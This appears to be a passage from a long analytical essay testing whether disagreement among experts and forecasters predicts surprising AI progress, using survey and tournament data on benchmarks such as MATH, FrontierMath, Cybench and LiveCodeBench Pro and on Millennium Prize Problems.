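| Handle telephone banking | 4.2–10 | 2.4 | 8 | Not by February 2023 | At most +1.2 |
| Transcribe speech | 3.5–7.5 | 2.1 | 5 | By February 2023 | At least +0.6 |
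| Write a bestseller | 10–20 | 2.0 | 15 | Not by February 2023 | At most +2.1 |
| Translate like a bilingual amateur | 5–9 | 1.8 | 5 | Not by February 2023 | At most +0.6 |

Because we have limits instead of exact values, we can't calculate an ordinary correlation, but we can compare tasks in pairs. Explaining game moves has a log ratio of at least +1.0 and translation at most +0.6, so explaining game moves came earlier relative to its forecast than translation did. It was also more disputed, so this pair supports the idea that disagreement predicts early surprises.

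The limits are tight enough to show which task came earlier relative to its forecast in 33 of the 136 possible pairs. It was the more disputed task in 15 pairs and the less disputed task in another 15, and in the other three the tasks were equally disputed. The rank correlation (Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which subtracts the second count from the first and divides by their sum) is zero.

That result depends heavily on whether we count the task of playing old Atari games as achieved. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published a system called Agent57. Levermore ruled that AI still could not do it three years later. If we follow Levermore, the more disputed task came earlier in 16 pairs and the less disputed one in seven, and the correlation rises to about 0.4.

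If the 2020 date is right, Atari is a very clear blind spot. AI managed the task about six months after the autumn 2019 survey, in which none of the 21 people who forecast it gave AI even a 10% chance of managing it in less than a year.

At most six tasks count as achieved, each appears in several pairs, and two are in mathematics, so neither correlation means much by itself. The two surveys worded some tasks slightly differently. For instance, the essay task was a high school essay in 2016 and a college essay in 2019.

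### How stable the disagreement ranking is

With so few people per task, the ranking by disagreement could easily be noise. One check is to rank the tasks by the spread of the same respondents' 90% dates instead of their 50% dates. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.65. The Putnam and the top-40 song are the two most disputed tasks in both, and translation and transcription are near the bottom of both. Other tasks move a lot, such as grouping images, which is one of the more disputed tasks on the 50% dates and one of the less disputed on the 90% dates.

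Repeating the pair comparison with the 90% dates gives similar results. If Atari counts as achieved in 2020, the more disputed task came earlier in 13 pairs and later in 20. If Atari doesn't count, the more disputed task came earlier in 16 pairs and later in 9.

Researchers' general optimism about AI does not seem to explain much of the spread in their task forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant correlation between when researchers expected human-level AI and when they expected AI to do individual tasks, such as folding laundry. Each person forecast only three tasks, though, so the survey could have missed a modest correlation.

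### Disagreement and later changes of mind

We can also check whether the tasks experts disagreed about in 2019 were the ones whose forecasts later changed. This avoids arguments about what AI has achieved. Forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks shifted to earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two.

For respondents who named years, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the shift in the average answer to each task after removing extreme answers. Across the same 17 tasks, the rank correlation between the 2019 spread and the shift towards earlier dates is −0.16, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.35. (The answers count years from the survey date, so part of each shift may just be the 14 months between surveys. That doesn't affect the ranking.)

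The correlation is slightly negative, but it is zero without one task, writing a bestseller. In 2019 the middle half of respondents expected AI to write a bestseller in 10 to 20 years, one of the narrowest spreads in the table. Between 2022 and 2023 the average answer moved 6.1 years earlier, the largest shift among the 32 tasks.

The combined date for the bestseller forecast had already moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. Most experts therefore gave similar answers within each survey and shifted together between surveys, as they would if they shared an error. The interquartile range excludes the few who disagreed strongly, including one who answered 1,000 years.

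The opposite happened with the task of working out the laws of a virtual world. Experts disagreed widely about it in 2019, and the average forecast later moved 3.5 years further away, so if disagreement predicted anything here, it was slower progress.

Most of the revisions are too noisy to interpret one by one. Only seven of the 32 have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and all seven are towards earlier dates. The longer record is also inconsistent. Between 2016 and 2019, forecasts moved earlier for 13 of 18 tasks, even though the later survey's question was about when AI would publicly achieve a task, a harder standard than feasibility. But when AI Impacts compared its own 2016 results with those of 2022 and 2023, 15 of 18 forecasts had moved later. The teams asked different questions and combined the answers differently, so some of these changes probably have little to do with progress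 in AI.

### A better test is now possible

The anonymised answers to the 2023 survey are public and would allow a better test. Anyone can use them to calculate the spread of answers for all 39 tasks, with about seven times as many people per task as in 2019. Several of the tasks also matter more for safety than playing Angry Birds, such as finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, fine-tuning a language model and replicating a machine-learning paper.

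The 2016 survey has become more useful too. Half of its respondents gave the probability that each task would be feasible within ten years, and their forecasts ranged from 90% for Angry Birds and 70% for StarCraft to 1% for writing a bestseller. Those ten years ended in mid-2026, so every task can now count as a success or a failure rather than "not yet due".

Judges still have to decide which of the tasks AI can do. They should not know which tasks the experts disagreed about, and where the judges themselves disagree about an outcome, as with Atari, the analysis should show the result under each judgment. Even then, with 39 tasks, the analysis would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.44 or higher, well above the 0.2 to 0.3 that seems plausible.

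## Checking the link against forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the problems of the researcher surveys. Most of their questions have exact criteria and resolve within a few years, which leaves less room to argue about what AI can do. But organisers usually report one combined forecast per question, which hides how far apart the individual forecasts were. We therefore often have to infer disagreement from other evidence, such as the gap between two groups' forecasts.

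### Nobody expected the jump on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The questions covered June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, which came to about $20 per person for each date. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the crowd's forecasts for 2022 with the outcomes:

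| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Outcome | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. Those ranges are a poor measure of disagreement because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the limit might explain the MMLU miss. It doesn't explain the MATH miss. Lifland had not reached the limit on that question and thought that even an unrestricted forecast would very probably have given such a high score less than a 5% chance.

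Other people also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the crowd did. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% by 2026, four years later. When separately recruited forecasters all miss in the same direction, the likely reason is an error they share.

If forecasters disagree more when evidence is scarce, their forecasts for the MATH benchmark should have varied widely, because researchers had tried only a few models on it. But everyone could see the same low starting score of 6.9%, and the benchmark's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, as Planned Obsolescence notes. Forecasters seem to have anchored on this. Google's Minerva model then reached 50.3% through several improvements other than size, including training on more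 mathematical text and taking the most common of many attempted answers, which alone added almost 17 points according to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022).

Such a jump had at least one precedent. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

The size of the MATH miss is partly due to luck. Google published Minerva's score on the day the question resolved, so a one-day delay would have made the forecast look much better. Measuring the surprise in time is more robust. The crowd expected a score of about 52% by June 2025, so models took less than a year to reach a level that the crowd had expected to take nearly four. That is a log ratio of about +2.1, which a one-day delay would hardly change.

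By mid-2022, both Steinhardt and the Hypermind crowd had published forecasts for June 2023, which allow a small test of whether disagreement predicts surprise. On MATH, Steinhardt's median was 73% and the crowd's was 64.1%. On MMLU, they were 82% and 72.5%. The gaps were similar, at 8.9 points on MATH and 9.5 on MMLU, but the errors were not. The MATH score was 69.6%, between the two forecasts and about 1 point from their average. The MMLU score was 86.4%, higher than both forecasts and about 9 points above their average. The size of the disagreement therefore did not indicate which error would be larger.

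### No pattern in the largest Metaculus misses

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Between 25 and 100 people forecast each question, and Metaculus combines their answers with its own formula. Prieto scored the combined forecast at the time each question closed, for the 69 questions that had resolved.

The forecasts were poor enough to be useful for studying surprises. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which zero means a forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% did worse than an even spread.

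Forecasters tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, but their biggest misses also included questions about computing power and economic indicators, and Prieto could find no common cause. These misses were not close, and none seemed to be due to a record-breaking paper appearing just before the deadline.

Prieto checked whether accuracy fell as the time between a question's closing and its resolution increased, but did not sort the questions by disagreement. Disagreement often grows with this horizon, as it did on LEAP's question about work hours, so if disagreement were linked to error, accuracy might have been lower on questions with longer horizons. Prieto found no such effect, but the 95% interval ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, a one-year difference in horizon could still change the score by about 0.7 in either direction, which is as large as the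 average score.

An earlier analysis of Metaculus AI questions, which Prieto cites, found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where people had updated them more often. This is weak evidence that forecasters' behaviour might give early warning of surprises. But frequent updates can come from fast-moving news as well as from disagreement, and forecasts near 50% leave the most room for both large revisions and large errors.

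A direct test on all 69 questions would have about a 70% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but it would probably miss one of 0.2. More questions may become available, since Sarma and colleagues call for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. They want organisers to track the accuracy of different kinds of forecaster. If organisers also published every individual forecast, researchers could compare disagreement with error.

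### How the choice of scale changes the result

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that subject experts and superforecasters had assigned to four AI outcomes, all of which were higher or earlier than most participants expected. The other columns are calculated from those probabilities:

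| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Average | Gap in points | Variance as a share of its ceiling | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 6.3 | 1.9% | 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39 |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 2.8% | 0.98 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 16.1% | 17.8 | 5.9% | 1.46 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 23.4 | 6.3% | 1.12 |

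Averaged across the two groups, surprise was greatest for the Olympiad and smallest for QuALITY. The order is exactly reversed for the gap between the groups in percentage points, so the rank correlation between disagreement and surprise is −1. Taken at face value, this fully supports the blind-spot hunch. When the gap is measured in log-odds, however, the rank correlation is 0. The Olympiad gap is then 1.39, which is 0.41 wider than the MATH gap.

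The result in percentage points is partly arithmetic, because the variance can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is the mean probability, and this keeps the gap small when both groups think an event is very unlikely. The correlation stays at −1 even after dividing the variance by that ceiling, which should reduce the problem. Suppose one group always gives four times the other's probability. At 40% and 10%, the variance is 12% of its ceiling, but at 4% and 1% it is only about 1%. The ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the probability, while the variance shrinks with its square. Dividing by the ceiling therefore makes groups that differ by a constant factor seem to agree more about unlikely events.

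The zero correlation in log-odds also depends on the order of MATH and MMLU, which were almost equally surprising. If we rank surprise by the superforecasters' probabilities alone, the two change places, the correlation in log-odds rises to 0.6, and the one in percentage points weakens to −0.8. Four questions have only 24 possible orderings, so a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in 12.

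Adding more questions of the same kind would leave two problems. Each gap is the difference between the probabilities the two groups gave to what actually happened, so nobody could have calculated it in 2022. The gap can also be small even if the groups' median forecasts were far apart, because both probabilities are close to zero when the outcome lies far beyond what either group expected. A usable early warning would have to compare the forecasts themselves, such as each person's median for the 2024 score.

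The four questions also include no outcome that came surprisingly late or that the forecasters thought likely. Three concern language benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together. The gap between the groups may also depend on very few people. On the tournament's question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the Forecasting Research Institute lists five subject experts and 27 to 32 superforecasters.

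In all four cases the experts, who expected faster progress, were closer to the truth. On climate technology the experts were again more optimistic, but they were further from the truth. They expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. It would therefore be risky to conclude that the more optimistic side of a dispute is usually right.

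### Discussion can hide a dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament that gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the stage at which we measure it.

For one question, experts and superforecasters predicted how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2030. The experts started far higher, but after discussion they lowered their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Both groups' final forecasts were roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this much too low and predicted that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. If that prediction is right, discussion made the experts less accurate and removed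 most of the disagreement that might have been a warning.

Forecasters can also correct mistakes through discussion and news. In the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. The AI experts gave much higher forecasts, and the superforecasters later raised theirs. The early disagreement may have shown only that more of the AI experts had already heard about Minerva.

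Organisers who want to use disagreement to predict surprises in AI capability should record it before participants talk to one another, and ask each person which recent results they know about.

### A disputed benchmark with almost no miss

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked the public to forecast how AI would develop in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 respondents. The respondents were not typical experts. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and that half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

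Five of the questions asked respondents to predict the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. The benchmarks were FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems), OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) and Cybench (cybersecurity competitions). Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Benchmark | Score given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
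|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (later 0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 85.8% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 70.0% |

The organisers published the spread of forecasts as charts, but we can roughly estimate it from the last column. On FrontierMath the median was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the ranges missed the outcome, so the people who gave those ranges must have been far from the median. If the forecasts follow a bell curve around the median and all the ranges are equally wide, the standard deviation of the forecasts was about 0.84 times half the width of a range.

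The same calculation gives a ratio of 0.67 for RE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, some ranges missed because the median was off, so disagreement can account for only part of the misses. The ratios for these two are at most 0.66 and 0.68. For Cybench, the ratio could be anything up to 0.97, which is too wide a range to be useful.

Relative to their stated uncertainty, forecasters disagreed more about FrontierMath than about RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified or OSWorld. But the median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, while those for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld missed by 7 and 13 points. This goes against the thin-knowledge hunch, though the evidence is limited to four benchmarks, simplified curves and the 127 to 149 people per question who gave valid ranges.

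Much of the disagreement about FrontierMath came from when people answered. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30 points below the eventual outcome before the announcement and around 10 points above it afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 after.

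The overall median was therefore accurate partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were much too low with forecasts that were somewhat too high. FrontierMath was an early surprise for people who answered before the announcement, because o3 passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. The case counts as a dispute without a surprise if we combine the two groups, and as a surprise followed by a change of mind if we separate them.

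### An outdated number can mislead everyone at once

The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, partly because respondents all started from a score that was too low. Binksmith and colleagues told them the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to 45% gives a forecast of 72%, which would have halved the miss.

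The survey's question about AI companies' revenue had a similar problem. It gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts their combined revenue at the end of 2024 closer to $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast for December 2025 was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have led to about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

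Forecasters' 80% ranges contained the outcome least often on the Cybench and revenue questions. An outdated starting figure shifts everyone's forecast in the same direction, so the spread of forecasts doesn't reveal it. Checking the figures forecasters rely on could catch some surprises with less effort than measuring disagreement.

Other errors on Cybench came from the forecasters' reasoning. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found that some hadn't extended the existing trend. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

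The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its assessment of its models' risk in several areas. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the company would report a "high" risk of its models helping people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, which makes it the least expected of the survey's yes-or-no outcomes, with a surprisal of 1.7 bits. But Binksmith and colleagues had said in May 2025 that the question would be impossible to resolve, because OpenAI had changed how it classified these risks. A test of whether disagreement predicts surprises should probably leave this question out.

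### Optimists and sceptics were about equally accurate

Binksmith and colleagues found that most of the survey's forecasts were positively correlated, so respondents who expected a high score on one question tended to expect high scores on others. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Some of the disagreement about each benchmark therefore reflected respondents' general outlook on AI progress, which cannot explain why one benchmark would be more surprising than another.

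On the five benchmark questions, there was no clear difference in accuracy between respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group had an average score of −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better. That difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores on the survey's leaderboard, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

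This probably happened because AI progress beat the forecasts on some benchmarks and fell short on others. AI Futures Project staff who took part did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. But Jonas Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, because they expected too much progress.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, had a similar experience. Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the o3 result arrived about a week after the forecast. Even a very good forecaster who is optimistic about AI can overestimate progress on most questions and still miss the next jump.

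### Whether a trend line would have done as well

Expert disagreement is only worth measuring if it improves on predictions based on past progress alone. Simple rules were hard to beat in the Persuasion Tournament, where individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts helped, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, and the combined forecasts did not beat the trend rule.

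This result covers all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and nuclear weapons. Simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change much faster. On the four AI Digest benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the scores first given to respondents would have missed by 40, or by 30 if we count the scores OpenAI announced for o3.

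Trend extrapolation is harder to beat. Steinhardt calculated in July 2022 that the best MATH score had been rising by 2.9 points a month, and the best MMLU score by 1.2 points. Extending both trends for a year from the June 2022 records gives 85.1% on MATH and 81.9% on MMLU. These forecasts miss by an average of 10.0 points, almost the same as the Hypermind crowd's 9.7, although the trend overshot on MATH and the crowd undershot on MMLU.

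Steinhardt's own forecasts missed by an average of only 3.9 points. They came from a one-hour exercise with a research group, which combined several approaches, such as listing improvements that researchers were likely to make and extending past trends while allowing for a slowdown. For MATH, the group estimated that progress would continue at about 60% of its earlier pace. That estimate alone gave a forecast of 71%, close to the actual 69.6%.

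Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend on a new benchmark because it has too few past scores. In August 2021 they had little more than one low score for MATH, and FrontierMath was less than two months old when o3 raised its record from 2% to about 24%. If expert disagreement can add anything to trend extrapolation, it will have to do so on benchmarks like these, but organisers have so far published too few individual forecasts to test this.

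## Checking the link against the expert panel running since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) allows a cleaner test than the tournaments because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the spread of individual experts' answers to many questions long before the outcomes are known. This means nobody can choose a measure of disagreement to fit surprises that have already happened.

The panel is also large enough to measure that spread well. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on its second survey, covers 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The 2019 survey of AI researchers had only 11 to 26 people per task.

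The panel had completed nine rounds and answered roughly 50 questions by June 2026, when the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) closed. Only some of the questions concern what AI can do, and most of those have distant deadlines. A question about mathematics had the most dramatic outcome.

### What the panel expected on the Millennium Prize Problems

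Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, panellists estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The last two columns below are calculated from the published quartiles.

| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Top tenth of experts | Width of middle half (points) | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
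| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 44.5% or more | 17 | 2.1 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 65.4% or more | 40 | 2.2 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30.3–80.8% | 95% or more | 50.5 | 2.3 |

LEAP describes the disagreement about 2040 as even larger than the disagreement about 2030. This is true in percentage points, but in log-odds the experts were about equally far apart on all three dates. The 2040 forecasts look more scattered mainly because they are nearer 50%.

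Comparing groups would have missed this dispute entirely. For 2030, the median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%.

### The fine print moved some of the forecasts

A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the seven problems in 2000, recognises the solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. AI counts as having "substantially assisted" if five specialists in the problem would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

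These rules make recognition by the end of 2027 very unlikely, because a solution had to be published before the end of 2025 to qualify in time. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert's 10% for 2027 is hard to reconcile with the rules, and the top tenth's 44.5% even more so. Many experts were probably forecasting when AI would find a solution rather than when the Clay Institute would recognise it.

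The same confusion could have widened the spread for 2030. Suppose two experts both see a 30% chance that somebody will publish an AI solution by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. An expert who remembers the two-year wait should answer 30% at most, while one who forgets it will answer 50%. Their answers would differ by at least 20 points even though they make the same forecast about AI.

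Experts also interpreted "substantially assist" differently. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speed-up of human work, while those with low forecasts applied the stricter standard in the rules.

### The evidence each side used

Many experts with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said the company, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year to 18 months. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems.

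Mayland gave the Hassabis statement more weight than anything else and had expected other panellists to do the same. But Mayland pointed out that some of them may never have seen it. Part of the disagreement may therefore have arisen because panellists had read different news stories.

The two sides also drew different conclusions from the same test results. Optimists saw gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and rising scores on FrontierMath as a trend that would continue. One mathematician on the panel replied that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI still solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

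This reflected a dispute about method. Most optimists thought better language models would be enough if they worked with human mathematicians and proof-checking software. Sceptics often thought a solution needed deep new concepts, which they did not expect from current kinds of AI. One sceptic doubted that training could take a model beyond human experts, because somebody has to create problems with a reward for solving them.

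Sceptics also relied on the historical record, in which mathematicians had solved one of seven problems in 25 years. That rate did not reflect how much progress they had made on Navier–Stokes, one of the other six. Quanta Magazine traces this progress to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence that the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes, can "blow up". Further results over the next few years led mathematicians to suspect that Navier–Stokes could too.

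### The solutions came early, but the question is still open

OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026, 51 weeks after the survey closed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company started work only on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Hassabis had been roughly right about the date and apparently right about the problem, but wrong about the company.

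A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed ten weeks later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on November 20, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) reports that the community behind the proof-checking language Lean has verified the proof. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. If so, the Navier–Stokes result had not led them to expect this one so soon.

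A straight line between the panel's median forecasts for 2030 and 2040 puts the chance of a recognised solution at 50% in mid-2038, nearly 13 years after the survey. Subtracting the Clay Institute's two-year wait leaves nearly 11 years until publication. OpenAI announced its solution one year after the survey. The log ratio of forecast to actual waiting time is therefore between +3.4 and +3.7, a very large early surprise with or without the two-year subtraction.

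The formal result, however, will almost certainly be "no" for the 2027 question, because a solution announced in September 2026 cannot complete a two-year wait by the end of 2027. Under the median forecast of 10%, that outcome has a surprisal of 0.15 bits. If the question had been about finding a solution, the outcome would have been "yes", with a surprisal of 3.3 bits. The Brier scores will also mislead anyone who wants to know which experts foresaw the proofs. An expert who gave 44.5% for 2027 will score about 0.20, which is worse than the 0.001 for an expert who gave 3%.

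The 2030 question could still go either way. Somebody has to publish a solution in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028, and mathematicians then have to accept it. Acceptance took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem whose solution the Clay Institute has recognised. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute does not consider formal verification enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. OpenAI will not seek the prize for Navier–Stokes, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), but this need not matter, because the Poincaré conjecture still counts as solved even though Grigori Perelman refused the prize.

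The date of the solution is more useful for testing early warnings than the date it was recognized. If we use the solution date, the Millennium question is a clear case of experts disagreeing widely before an early surprise. But they disagreed partly about the Clay Institute's rules, and we can't tell from the published quartiles how much of the disagreement was about AI.

### Coding scores passed the 2030 forecast almost at once

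The panel's fourth survey, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, included LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

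The institute also describes substantial disagreement on this question. At least a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more by 2030, which is nearly twice the median expert's forecast. So this too looks like a disputed question with an early surprise.

The surprise looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, covering three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, so the panel was off by about three. If we treat the 15 as a random sample of such problems, the 95% interval around GPT-5.2's score runs from about 15% to 58%. The model was very probably better than the median expert had expected, but it may not have been much better.

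### Two other capability forecasts are not yet due

The median expert predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 75% by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The top quarter of forecasts therefore started just below 90%, about 15 points above the median. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Progress has been fast, but a score below 75% can't yet count as a surprise in either direction.

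In the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, participants forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

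On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About 84% of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened. The record would have to rise only about another 10% to pass the forecast, so an early surprise is likely, though it may be small.

The three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, but they disagreed much more about when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from Mythos's result. If the horizon reaches eight hours by 2027, that will be earlier than all three groups expected, and the surprise will be much larger for the public.

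Some capability questions may remain in dispute even after the results come in. The fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. On this question, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's summary made superforecasters look more bullish than the full report did. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled humans. That falls short of beating them, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems have been improving while the human scores have stayed fixed.

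### Disputes about adoption will take longer to settle

Experts disagreed at least as much about some questions that depend on how quickly people adopt AI. They forecast what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2030 the median was 5%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 2.2% to 10%. For 2040 the median was 25%, and the middle half ran from 10% to 50%, the same range as for a Millennium solution by 2030. (The numbers mean different things, since one is a share of sales and the other a probability.)

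Superforecasters usually expect slower progress than the experts, but on this question their median forecast for 2040 was higher, at 45%. The experts disagreed partly because they defined "AI-discovered drug" differently. The question covered only AI methods that became available after 2022, but one expert assumed that earlier machine learning would count. Others disagreed about whether AI can shorten clinical trials, which benchmark results will not settle.

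For self-driving trips, by contrast, the median expert's and Mayland's forecasts differ by a factor of more than three for 2027 but are almost the same for 2030. In the last quarter of 2024, self-driving cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while Mayland expected 2.2% and 17.3%. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year. The median expert's figures imply that it triples every year until 2027 and then grows by about 40% a year. A study that used only the 2030 forecasts would miss most of this disagreement.

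Here are the main questions together, with the most useful published sign of disagreement for each.

| Question | Median expert | Sign of disagreement | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium problem by 2030 | 20% | Middle half 10–50% | Two solutions by November 2026, neither yet recognised |
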